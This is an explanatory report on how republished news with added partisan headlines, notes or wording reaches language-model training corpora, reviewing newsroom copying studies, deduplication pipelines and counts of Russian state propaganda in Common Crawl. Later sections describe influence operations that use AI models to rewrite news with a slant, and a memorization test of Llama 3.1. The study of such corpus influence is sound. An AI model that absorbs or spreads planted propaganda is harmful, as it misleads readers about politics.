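# Republished news with added partisan text in the web data that trains language models

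## How a republished article reaches a training corpus

Much of the news on the web is first published by a news agency or newspaper and then republished by other sites, some of which add an editor's note, a different headline, a slogan or an appeal for subscribers. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to produce text by predicting the next word in enormous collections of writing. Most of that writing comes from the web, so it includes these copies. Developers remove as many duplicates as they can before training, because repeated text wastes computation and makes a model more likely to repeat its training text word for word. It is much less clear how much of the added text remains, and whether it biases what a model writes about politics.

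### Why one article appears on many sites

A news agency, or wire service, employs reporters and sells their work to other news organisations. The best-known international agencies are the Associated Press, Reuters and Agence France-Presse. Subscribers can publish agency reports with little or no editing, and because their political views differ widely, the agencies deliberately write in a flat style. In *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale*, Nicholls (2019) notes that copying a competitor's whole article breaches journalistic ethics, but licensed agency reports are meant to be republished.

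A *syndicated article* is one that an organisation writes and others publish under licence or by permission. A *republished copy* is any page that carries all or most of another outlet's article, licensed or not. The second term is more useful for describing training data because licensed and unlicensed copies can contain the same words.

Websites can republish some news without paying for it. *A Journalists Guide to Creative Commons 2.0* estimates that around 300 news outlets release stories under Creative Commons licences, which are standard public licences that let others republish without asking. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson, supplies its articles free through an RSS feed, a machine-readable list of new items that makes it easy for software to republish everything as it arrives. Some outlets restrict this practice.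 *Steal Our Stories*, the republishing terms of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, forbids automatic republishing. The *Republishing guidelines* of The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, rule out systematic republishing of all its articles.

These publishers allow only small edits. ProPublica lets a republisher change "yesterday" to "last week", and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *DCNF Republishing Guidelines and Agreement* permits cuts for length as long as the meaning stays the same. None of the three sets of terms mentions headlines or editor's notes, so a site seems free to leave the body unchanged and add its own verdict in a headline or note above it.

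### What republishers change

Suppose a news agency sends out a 600-word report that a state senate has voted 21 to 19 to raise the minimum wage. The alterations below are also invented, but each is of a familiar kind.

| Change | Example | Added framing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice at the end | "Republished with permission" | No, unless it promotes a cause or an outlet |
| Editor's note | "Remember this vote when your local diner closes" | Yes |
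| New headline | "Senators vote to kill jobs" | Yes, if the headline carries a judgement |
| Altered words in the body | "supporters" becomes "union bosses" | Yes, if the new words carry a judgement |
| Full rewrite | The same facts in new sentences | Sometimes, but the result is no longer a copy in wording |

*Added framing* here means text, added or changed by a republisher, that tells readers how to judge the event or promotes a cause or outlet. Many changes fall outside this definition. *Duplicate News Story Detection Revisited* (Alonso, Fetterly and Manasse, 2013) describes syndicated stories that run with local headlines, new captions and extra paragraphs of local interest. An added paragraph on how a local senator voted, for example, changes the article without telling readers what to think of the vote.

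Republication notices are hard to classify. The news outlet Capital & Main asks for a line that names it as the producer and adds "It is republished here with permission", which is neutral. ProPublica requires republishers to keep its invitation to sign up for a newsletter, which is promotional but hardly partisan. The Daily Caller News Foundation's notice is mostly a licensing offer, with content "available without charge to any legitimate news publisher", but it also describes the foundation as "independent and nonpartisan". That phrase promotes the outlet, so it counts as weak added framing under the definition, even though it contains no opinion about a politician or a bill.

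A notice of this kind differs from a partisan note in what a model could learn from it and in how often it is repeated. The note about the diner links a named event to a harm, while a licence notice links an outlet to a licensing address. A licence notice also recurs, nearly word for word, under thousands of unrelated articles, whereas an editor's note is specific to one article and may appear only once on the web. Software that searches for repeated text therefore has a decent chance of finding the notice and almost none of finding the note. A partisan slogan at the foot of every page is as repetitive as a licence notice and as opinionated as an editor's note. The wording of stock notices can also vary. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Staff Biographies* page has "eligible" where the republishing terms have "legitimate".

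Licence notices that remain in training data are evidence about how well cleaning works, but not yet about political influence.

### From web page to training text

Suppose four sites use the wage story. A city newspaper runs it unchanged, with the agency's credit at the end. A television station's site gives it a new headline and adds the local paragraph. A taxpayers' campaign group puts the note about the diner above it and a slogan below. A blogger rewrites the whole story.

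First a crawler, a program that visits pages and saves them, has to find the four pages. The largest public source is Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives part of the web and gives the archive away in roughly monthly releases called *snapshots*. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, captured between 7 and 20 August. Only 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to Common Crawl. An old news page can therefore appear in many snapshots, and a corpus that draws on many snapshots contains both repeated saves of the same page and copies of the same article from different sites.

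A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on news sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as reputable and on sites it rates as sources of misinformation. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Between 40 and 50% of the reputable sites barred Common Crawl's crawler. This suggests that the newspaper's copy of the wage story could be closed to the crawler while the campaign group's copy stays open, although the study measured whole sites and a partisan republisher need not be a misinformation site. The inference also applies less to older snapshots, because in September 2023 only 23% of the reputable sites barred any AI crawler. A publisher's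 own terms also do little to keep crawlers away from republished copies. Truthout's *republish our work* page invites republishing and forbids AI training, but its robots.txt file covers only its own site.

The saved page is HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display, and most of it is not the article. *AICC* (2025), which presents a corpus built with a new kind of extraction software, lists navigation menus, advertisements, sidebars and footers among the boilerplate to separate from the article. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) explains how common extraction programs try to remove it. jusText cuts the page into blocks and classifies each by its length, the share of its text that is links, and how often common words like "the" occur. Resiliparse relies on simple rules about HTML tags.

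jusText is likely to remove a menu. It should keep an editor's note, because the note consists of normal sentences, contains few links and sits right next to the article. It is less likely to keep a three-word slogan or a notice full of links. Some well-known corpora, such as C4 and Dolma, skipped this step and used Common Crawl's plain-text files, which keep more of the boilerplate, so the slogan probably stays in those corpora too.

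Publishers that license their articles for free republication often ask for a canonical link, a line of hidden code that identifies the original page. Extraction removes this link with the rest of the code, so the remaining plain text has no reliable mark of which copy came first. The choice of extractor also affects which pages remain. When Li and colleagues ran three extractors on the same pages and then applied identical filtering and deduplication, 61% of the pages that remained did so under only one extractor. The newspaper's copy might remain under one extractor and the television station's under another, for reasons unrelated to the news.

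The next step is quality filtering. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the whole path for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, so it is a good guide to the remaining steps. The model's developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots. They removed documents that came from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, were too short or too long, contained too many symbols or too much internal repetition, or were not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents. None of these filters tests for political slant. The newspaper's copy and the campaign group's copy share nearly all their words, so they will usually pass or fail together, unless the campaign group's address is on the blocklist.

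Deduplication compares the copies of an article with one another. *Near-duplicates* share most of their wording but are not identical, so a simple test for equality misses them. A *duplicate cluster* is a group of documents that a deduplication method treats as copies of one another, and the *surviving copy* is the one it keeps. A cluster can contain rather different pages because, as Alonso and colleagues point out, one page may nearly match a second, and the second a third, without the first and third being similar. An earlier detection method that they tested also marked many pages as duplicates mainly because the pages shared a site's navigation text.

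The Olmo 3 developers removed duplicates in three rounds. The first removed exact copies, which cut the collection from 38.7 to 12.8 billion documents. The second removed near-duplicates, which left 9.8 billion. Their example of a near-duplicate was "documents copied across multiple domains that differ only in headers or footers", which fits a syndicated article fairly well. The third cut long repeated passages out of the remaining documents. For the wage story, the first round would reduce repeated captures of the newspaper's page to one copy, provided the extracted text had not changed between visits. The second would probably group the versions from the newspaper, the television station and the campaign group together, since a short note changes little in a 600-word article. Neither round would detect the rewritten version as a duplicate.

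Deduplication then keeps one copy, chosen without regard to framing. The *Olmo 3* pipeline keeps the copy with the latest crawl date. If the crawler visited the campaign group's site last, the version with the note about the diner stays and the two plain versions are removed. Reflection, an AI company, instead removed the document that ranked lower on source priority and quality, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That might favour the newspaper, depending on how the ranking treats the two sites. Reflection also removed near-duplicates before most of its filtering, so the surviving copy can fail a later filter and the story can be lost from the corpus, even if another copy would have passed.

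The third round of deduplication in *Olmo 3* targets repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, which is about 500 characters of English. The Daily Caller News Foundation's full notice is a little over 400 characters, so it is too short to be targeted unless the text next to it repeats too.

Duplicates can also reappear when developers combine ready-made corpora, because many of these were built from the same Common Crawl pages. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), on a small model for phones and similar devices, reports that deduplication within and across its sources removed 11.6% of all tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). Most of the duplication was between corpora derived from Common Crawl.

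Developers then choose how much of each part of the remaining text to use, a step called mixing. In *Olmo 3*, the web text is divided into 24 topics, including politics, and each topic is divided into 20 quality tiers. The developers discarded low tiers, repeated the best text up to seven times, and gave science and software much more weight than they have on the open web. Reflection kept nine of its 20 tiers of English web text and repeated them about 1.5 times on average. Both teams therefore deliberately added some repetition after removing duplicates. A surviving copy of the wage story might enter training several times or not at all, depending on its quality score.

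The next step is pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in stretches of text and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The plain text may contain nothing that separates the campaign group's note from the agency's report, except a label such as "Editor's note" if the site used one. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which can continue a text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions.

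The text can have two distinct effects on that model. *Memorization* is the ability to reproduce a passage of training text exactly or nearly exactly. A *political association* is a tendency to link a person, party, event or policy with a favourable or unfavourable judgement. A model might reproduce a licence notice perfectly without linking the foundation behind it to either kind of judgement. Thousands of notes might also lead it to associate minimum wages with an unfavourable judgement, even if it can't reproduce any of them.

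### Three questions for the evidence

Newsroom studies mostly set out to measure copying, rather than how many copies have added framing. Nicholls, for instance, treats agency attribution notices as noise, along with web text left over after cleaning. A count of copied articles is therefore an upper bound on the number with added framing, which may be much lower.

How many framed copies reach the training data after deduplication depends on which member of each cluster remains and how often the mixing step repeats it. Even a high removal rate is not enough to determine the number, as the wage story shows. Ideally someone would compare the share of framed copies before and after deduplication.

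If a corpus contains a partisan note, a model trained on it could have learned from that note. But a political lean in the model could also come from ordinary opinion columns, social media posts or later training. To attribute the lean to republished news, a researcher would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the added text, or find framing so distinctive that its traces in the model could hardly have come from anywhere else.

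## What studies of news sites show about copying and added text

*An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers* (Horne and Adalı, 2018) is the most detailed study of what republishers change. It covers over 54,000 articles that 92 sites published between 7 April and 14 July 2017. The sites ranged from the Associated Press (AP) and the BBC to partisan blogs, satire sites and conspiracy sites such as Infowars. Sixty-seven of the sites had at least one article that nearly matched an article on another site.

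### Copies and their headlines

To find matches, Horne and Adalı turned the body of each article into a list of numbers, one per word. A word gets a high number if it is frequent in that article and rare in the others. They calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, which is 1 if two articles use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. They counted a pair as a copy if it scored above 0.90 and both articles were published in the same two-week period. They treated the article with the earlier timestamp as the original, which is occasionally misleading. For example, the neo-Nazi Daily Stormer looked like a source for mainstream outlets because it had posted the text of Donald Trump's speeches almost a day before they did.

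A threshold of 0.90 leaves room for quite a lot of added text. Take the 600-word wage story again, and suppose for simplicity that each of its words occurs once and has equal weight. If a republisher adds n words, none of which is in the original, the similarity of the two versions is

√(600 / (600 + n)).

A 10-word editor's note gives a score of 0.99, and the score falls to 0.90 only when the note reaches about 140 words. These figures are rough, because real articles repeat words and unusual words in a note would carry more weight. Still, a short partisan note would not stop a page from counting as a copy, and the 2017 data could easily include pages with such notes.

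Horne and Adalı did not count copies with added text. They found that copies of agency stories got more Facebook shares than the originals, and they ruled out added commentary as the reason because they had looked only at verbatim copies. That seems hasty, since their similarity threshold also lets through copies with added text, but their own explanation, that the republishers had bigger audiences, is probably right.

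They did compare headlines. In 58.6% of copies, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the new headline and the original was more than 0.10. If all words have equal weight, replacing one word in an eight-word headline is enough to exceed that threshold, so the 58.6% includes many harmless edits.

Some edits slanted an article by changing only its headline. USA Today reported that Trey Gowdy, the new chair of the House Oversight Committee, planned to put less emphasis on the Russia investigation. Freedom Daily, a right-wing site, ran the same article under the headline "BREAKING Trey Gowdy Exposes Massive Scam By Hillary And Obama". The left-leaning magazine Salon republished an article from NPR, the US public radio network. NPR's headline was a question about whether readers' health coverage would change, and Salon replaced it with one that began "Death by 1000 cuts".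 By contrast, when the public broadcaster PBS reworded an AP headline about new ways to track schools, it kept the meaning.

Horne and Adalı also tested which kinds of words and punctuation differed at 17 sites that changed headlines often or heavily. The main differences at CBS News and PBS, both mainstream sites, were less punctuation and slightly more quotation. Headlines at five alternative sites, including The Gateway Pundit and Truthfeed, had more negative words and more words from a list associated with bias, such as "corruption" and "propaganda". Salon's headlines also had more words from that list, as well as more positive words.

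This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test compared all of a site's headlines with the original headlines of the articles it had copied. The test would give the same result if The Gateway Pundit used negative words mainly in headlines for its own stories. The examples show that some sites add a slant to the headlines of articles they copy, but the test does not measure how often this happens.

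True Pundit, a right-wing aggregator, copied more than any other site. It took more than 160 articles from the Daily Caller, credited the source every time and never changed a headline. It kept the Daily Caller News Foundation's licence notice and licensing contact details at the end of the articles. The notice was the version that offers content to any "eligible" publisher. Infowars did the same on a smaller scale. In about three months, True Pundit published well over a hundred nearly identical notices. The study shows no sign that True Pundit added any partisan text of its own.

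True Pundit had little reason to add partisan text, since the Daily Caller already writes for conservative readers. Alternative sites in general rarely changed the headlines of articles they took from one another. This copying could still affect a language model, because it repeats any slant in the original. That effect comes from repetition, and would occur even if republishers added no text.

Credit lines were usually plain as well. When Truthfeed copied articles from Breitbart, a larger right-wing site, it put only "Breitbart says:" above the text. But Infowars, Veterans Today and Alternative Media Syndicate copied articles from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, without naming it.

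### Copying within and across political groups

The copies that matter most for added framing are those in which a partisan site republishes a neutral report. *Different Spirals of Sameness* (Horne, Nørregaard and Adali, 2019), a larger study, gives some idea of how common they are. It uses 713,000 articles collected from 194 sites between February and November 2018. The researchers lowered the threshold to 0.85, which by the same rough formula allows about 230 new words on a 600-word article. They also matched each copy to a single original so that one widely copied story would not produce dozens of overlapping pairs.

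An algorithm then grouped sites that copied from one another unusually often. Horne and colleagues describe the five groups as US mainstream, UK mainstream, left-wing blogs, right-wing and conspiracy sites, and a mixture of Russian state media and conspiracy sites. Their counts add up to about 36,800 copies, or roughly 5% of the articles, and 78% of those copies were between sites in the same group. The 5% is probably low for news in general, because the collection left out small local outlets, many of which depend on news agencies.

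Sites copied from others in their group in much the same way, whatever the group's politics. Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning site that the algorithm placed in the US mainstream group, copied more from that group than any other member did, including an AP report that Nevada might elect a legislature with a female majority. Raw Story republished an essay from Alternet, another left-wing site, about how to talk to conservatives who had gone "fully fact-free". The Russophile, an aggregator, ran a report from the Russian state agency Tass about a fighter jet with hypersonic missiles.

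Right-wing sites copied 2,477 articles from US mainstream sites. The Drudge Report accounts for 2,038 of these, but it is mainly a page of links to other sites, so many may be the original pages collected a second time through its feed. The conservative Western Journal copied 160, and the other right-wing sites copied 279, mostly speeches by Trump or reports of something he had said. Without Drudge, this large collection contains only about 440 near-verbatim copies of US mainstream articles on right-wing sites in ten months. That leaves few pages where partisan notes could appear, although the count would miss any page with enough commentary to push the score below 0.85.

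Horne and colleagues had a second method that could catch such pages. It looks for identical passages of more than 170 characters and counts two articles as a partial copy if those passages total at least 350 characters, only about 60 words. In one case, the right-wing site One America News ran the whole of a Reuters report that Christine Blasey Ford would testify against the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh. NPR's site, the left-wing sites Mother Jones and Politicus USA, and The Russophile ran parts of it. A partial copy could be a long opinion piece that includes a few paragraphs from Reuters, or a reporter's own article with some agency background. Horne and colleagues used partial copies only for case studies and reported no overall rate for them.

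Right-leaning sites feature heavily in this research, partly because they copied more. Sites in the right-wing group copied from each other 2,133 times, compared with 266 times among the left-wing blogs, though the right-wing group had about twice as many sites. Horne and colleagues suggest that left-wing sites write more long opinion pieces of their own. The choice of sites may matter too, since the collection started from mainstream outlets and alternative ones named in earlier studies of misinformation.

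Copying can be much more common on a single contested subject. In *Ecosystem or Echo-System?*, Starbird, Arif and colleagues (2018) gathered articles that Twitter users linked to in mid-2017 when discussing the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation in Syria. Of 1,680 distinct articles, 558 matched an article on another site at the same 0.85 threshold. One AP report about the murder of seven volunteers appeared on 44 sites, nearly always with credit to the AP. Articles hostile to the White Helmets circulated among a different set of sites, where the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik supplied material to others and sometimes republished theirs. Many outlets also repeat state material in China's scripted news and the pro-Kremlin Pravda network.

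### How much of the news is copied

Studies of whole national markets report far more copying than 5%, partly because they include many customers of the same news agency and count smaller overlaps. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, tracked what 86 French outlets published online in 2013. Their software grouped articles by news event and searched each article for passages of at least 100 characters that were identical to earlier coverage of the same event. They found that 32.6% of the text was original.

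A passage of 100 characters is only about 17 words, so two outlets that quote the same sentence from a minister can count as copying. The result also covers only the articles that the software could assign to an event, which made up 40% of all the text. If the other 60% contained no copying, the copied share of all the text would be about 27%. That 60% was mostly local news, one-off reports and opinion pieces, so it probably contained little copying.

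Most of the copying was routine use of news agency text. On average, 61% of an article's text came from other outlets, but this fell to 16% when Cagé and colleagues excluded text from agencies. Nearly 17% of articles had less than 1% original text. These come closest to republished copies in the sense used here, but they have almost no room for an editor's note. The median article was 14% original. That portion would include any added note or slogan, along with new quotations, local facts and updates, but the study did not sort the original text into these types.

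*Pulling a rabbit out of a hat* (Šķestere, 2025) compared 1,318 articles on leading Latvian news sites with 1,434 reports from LETA, the country's only national news agency. All covered one reform of local government and dated from January 2019 to July 2020. The study counted 47% of the articles as based on agency copy because their cosine similarity to a LETA report was at least 0.5. It counted 37% as near-verbatim copies because they scored at least 0.65 on a measure based on Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, rescaled so that 1 means identical.

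Both thresholds are much looser than the 0.90 of the 2017 study. The software also removed common words and reduced the rest to their stems before comparing texts, so it ignored many small edits. The interviews are more informative about those edits. The editor-in-chief of tvnet.lv, one of the heaviest users of LETA, told Šķestere that his staff edit most agency articles that go on the front page and leave the less important ones unchanged. If other newsrooms work this way, most agency copies on ordinary news sites have no added framing.

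Agencies also reuse each other's reporting. *Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,037 English-language articles from the Slovenian Press Agency with over 237,000 reports that 15 foreign agencies had supplied to it in seven languages. The study used a language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, with similar lists for sentences that have similar meanings, even in different languages. It counted a pair of sentences from the same day as reuse if their similarity was above 0.6 and the foreign report had arrived first.

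The paper's abstract says 52% of the Slovenian articles reused text, but the count in the paper, 387 out of 1,037, is 37%. Few of the matches were simple copies, since only 4.4% linked one sentence to exactly one other and the rest involved combinations of several sentences. Articles tended to open with original text and reuse material further down. Even 37% may overstate copying, because the method cannot distinguish a paraphrase from a similar sentence with a different meaning. Kuntur and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, it cannot detect a change of stance, so it does not help find added framing.

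| Study | Material | What counts as copying | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horne and Adalı | 92 sites, 2017 | Whole article, cosine above 0.90 | 67 sites had a match |
| Horne and colleagues | 194 sites, 2018 | Whole article, cosine of 0.85 or more | About 5% of articles |
| Starbird and colleagues | Articles on the White Helmets, 2017 | Whole article, cosine of 0.85 or more | 33% of articles |
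| Cagé and colleagues | 86 French outlets, 2013 | Identical passage of 100 characters or more | 67% of text about shared events |
| Šķestere | Latvian sites, one reform, 2019–2020 | Levenshtein score of 0.65 or more | 37% of articles |
| Kuntur and colleagues | One Slovenian agency, 2023 and 2025 | A sentence with similar meaning | 37% of articles |

None of these studies counted how many copies had a note, slogan or commentary added to the body. Evidence of changes to the body comes mostly from individual cases that somebody happened to notice.

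### Changes inside agency reports

The best-documented case is from Fox News. Gingerich (2023), in *Fox News is altering language in AP and Reuters articles*, a report for the liberal watchdog Media Matters, compared wire stories on the Fox website with the agencies' own versions. Between 27 April and 20 June 2023, Fox changed the wording of 18 AP articles and one Reuters article about laws on medical treatment for transgender people. It replaced "gender-affirming care" with terms such as "sex change" or "sex reassignment", while crediting the articles only to the agencies. For instance, the AP wrote that 15 states had banned gender-affirming care, and Fox changed this to a ban on "sex changes for minors".

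In one article, Fox replaced a term inside a quotation. Lynn Findley, a Republican state senator in Oregon, had spoken of minors seeking "gender-affirming care", but the Fox version quoted him as saying "sex reassignment care". After Gingerich published, Fox restored the quotation and put a short correction note at the end of the article, but the other changes were still in place a day after publication. The Advocate's *Fox News Accused of Altering AP & Reuters Stories* reproduces the correction note.

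Media Matters campaigns against Fox, but its list gives the date and the changed wording for each article, and the correction confirms the most serious item. Whether the other changes count as added framing depends on how one views the two terms. The AP tells reporters in its style guide to avoid "sex change" as outdated, while the Fox presenter Laura Ingraham had called "gender-affirming care" a misleading euphemism. Since each side thinks the other's term prejudges the issue, replacing one with the other is likely to affect how readers judge the laws.

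The agencies' rules allow some editing. An AP spokesperson told Gingerich that customers may edit a report's headline and text as long as the report stays accurate, but may not alter quotations. Reuters said that clients may not alter or distort the editorial meaning of its content. The AP's rule therefore seems to let a republisher add some framing, such as a slanted but accurate headline.

Edits like these would be very hard to detect in the large studies. Replacing a two-word phrase a few times in a 600-word article barely lowers its similarity to the original, and comparing headlines doesn't detect the change at all. One of the Fox articles even used "sex changes" in the opening sentence and the AP's wording further down.

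An agency credit can also be false. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Thou Shalt Not Bear False Witness* (2013) describes a story about a transgender teacher on OneNewsNow, a site run by the conservative American Family Association. The story had an AP byline although the AP had nothing to do with it, and the site changed the attribution a day later, after bloggers pointed this out. A researcher who identified agency copies by byline would have counted this partisan story as an AP report. Both cases came to light because political opponents were checking conservative sites, so they don't show whether left-leaning sites alter agency text less often.

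### Articles that AI rewrites with a slant

Language models have made it easy to change the slant of a whole article. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. They collected nearly everything it had posted and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. The site used stolen news mainly to make itself look genuine, and placed invented stories among it, such as one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts.

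Until 20 September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit and RT, and sometimes replaced the name of the original outlet with its own. From that day, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles instead. Searches for passages from the rewritten articles found no matches, but Wack and colleagues could often identify the source because it had the same facts, quotations and images and was published on the same day.

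A few articles still contained notes from the model that revealed its instructions. According to one note, the text "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". Another mentioned a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. Because so few articles had such notes, it is unclear whether the operators gave the same instructions for every article.

The change also affected where DC Weekly got its articles. While it copied word for word, it relied on a few sites that already had the slant it wanted, much as True Pundit relied on the Daily Caller. Once a model could add the slant, the site began to draw on Fox News, translated Russian state media and mainstream outlets. Its daily output rose to 2.4 times the level of its busier period before the change. Wack and colleagues can't rule out other causes, such as extra staff. In a survey experiment,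 they found that the rewritten articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, uses the same method on a larger scale. The security company Recorded Future (2024) concluded from similar leftover instructions that the network very likely copied real news articles and had AI add partisan bias. It was publishing over 19,000 articles a month in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. Recorded Future reported in a follow-up that the network's sources at that time included mainstream and conservative US media and Russian state outlets. Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* reports that the network has since grown to more than 300 sites. The network also seems to have stopped depending on commercial AI services, since Recorded Future (2025) identified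 two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model, with the safety restrictions removed, that it probably runs on its own machines.

Recorded Future found little or no sharing of the early output on social media as of June 2024, so few people seem to have read it. A web crawl can still include pages with few readers, although crawlers are less likely to find pages that few other sites link to. Most of the sentences in these pages are new, so searching the crawl for shared wording would at best find the quotations that the model left intact.

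## What has been counted in training corpora

Counts of copied news in training data are cruder than the newsroom studies. They show how many documents are near-duplicates, or which sites the documents came from, but not what republishers added.

### Duplicates in web text and in news

The standard early figures come from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), which covers C4, about 360 million web pages from a single Common Crawl snapshot, and RealNews, 31 million articles from the news sites in Common Crawl. Two documents counted as near-duplicates if MinHash, which estimates overlap in wording from short fingerprints, matched them and if turning one into the other took fewer than one edit for every five tokens of the longer text.

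By this test, 3.04% of the documents in C4 and 13.63% of those in RealNews, a news corpus, were near-duplicates. Passages of at least 50 tokens that also occurred elsewhere in the corpus made up 7.18% of C4 and 19.4% of RealNews.

The kinds of duplicates also differed. In C4, many were pages generated from a template, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates. In news text, many were copies of the same article on several sites with slightly different formatting. One pair was identical except that one version began with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)". The higher rate of duplication in news is unsurprising, because most other web pages aren't distributed to subscribers the way news agency articles are.

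The makers of both corpora had already removed some duplicates, so these rates count only those that remained. For RealNews, they had compared only the first 100 characters of each article, so they would have missed copies with a new opening. The 13.63% probably includes some copies with editor's notes, but Lee and colleagues did not study what the copies added.

The duplication rate can be even higher where a few news sites dominate a language's web. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which presents a corpus and models for Armenian, reports that deduplication removed 22.4% of 5.82 million documents. The same procedure removed only 0.9% of a Russian collection from the same crawler. A second deduplication program flagged 23.5% of the Armenian documents, so the high rate doesn't depend on the software. The paper attributes the rate to Armenian news, and three outlets do supply 44% of the finished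 corpus. However, the Armenian and Russian collections may also differ in how much news they contain.

Repeated captures and boilerplate also contribute to duplicate rates, however, as *Olmo 3* notes, so these rates do not measure republishing alone. Repeated captures alone can double a count. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a widely used family of corpora built from Common Crawl. FineWeb's makers removed duplicates within each snapshot but not between them. Deduplicating the whole collection would have cut the 118 million articles to 58 million.

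Other developers look for duplicates across web snapshots. *K2-V2* (2025), a paper on an open language model, describes removing near-duplicates across 99 snapshots at once. Because methods differ, the same republished copy might appear several times in one corpus and once or not at all in another.

### How much of a corpus is news

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) ranked the sites in C4 by how much text each supplied. Google's patent site came first, and the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and Al Jazeera were all in the top 25. News is therefore prominent in C4, but a list of the largest sites can't show what share of the whole corpus is news.

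Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found in *What's In My Big Data?* that the New York Times supplied more pages to C4 than any other site, yet less than 0.05% of the total, or at most about 180,000 of 365 million pages. Thousands of small local and partisan sites could together supply far more news than the well-known outlets, and they are the most likely to depend on other outlets' articles.

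Dodge and colleagues also found that tone varies with the source. They counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". Across C4, 73.2% of these words were positive in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish", compared with 65.7% in those mentioning "Arab". The gap of 7.5 percentage points narrowed to 4.5 in New York Times articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera articles. So the choice of sites can change which associations a corpus contains. But the outlets published different articles, so the comparison doesn't show how much a republisher can change the tone of one article.

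### State propaganda in Common Crawl

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, searched Common Crawl for articles from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that use AI tools to publish in bulk. Its report, *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), counts these articles and also tests a model.

The whole archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the growth partly to the site's robots.txt file and its sitemap, a list of pages that helps crawlers find them.

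The count has risen steeply but is still small. Even if a single snapshot the size of August 2026's held all 40,000 pages, they would make up about 19 of every million pages in it. DFRLab predicts that the material will "almost certainly" skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but a page count can't establish that.

DFRLab tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the researchers used older material.

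In the clearest case, the model reproduced almost word for word an RT article from January 2023 that promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model also reproduced most of a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War.

The test failed on Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to a Russian influence operation called Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. It also failed on articles from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Common Crawl archived these articles as empty pages because its crawler does not run the JavaScript that loads their text. Press releases on Glassbridge's sites did not have this problem, and the model could complete the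 phone numbers and web addresses in some of them.

DFRLab thinks the 17 captures probably explain why the model had learned the RT article's content. That may be right, but 17 captures of one article are hard to compare with 10,000 pages from a whole site, since Common Crawl may have saved each of those pages only once or twice. DFRLab also searched by web address, which misses copies on other sites, and the newsroom studies found many sites that republish RT. The model may therefore have been trained on the article more than 17 times, or fewer times if Meta removed duplicates. Meta may also have filtered out Reliable Russian News altogether.

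DFRLab warns that a page in Common Crawl may never reach a given model, because developers filter and deduplicate the text first. It adds that Llama 3.1 is about two generations behind the leading models and that text completion can't reconstruct a model's training data. The model reproduced RT's own words, which is evidence of memorization, but the test didn't include added framing or measure political associations.

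An earlier count of Pravda pages is much larger and much less reliable. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 web domains that he linked to the network. He found nearly 2 million documents for 2024 alone, although he did not analyse any in English. About two thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia both have established newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, so the total probably includes a lot of ordinary journalism. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

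### Which news sites keep AI crawlers out

Site counts also depend on which publishers allow crawlers. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) looked for rules against GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, in the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check.

| Rating of the outlet | Share that bar GPTBot |
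| --- | --- |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

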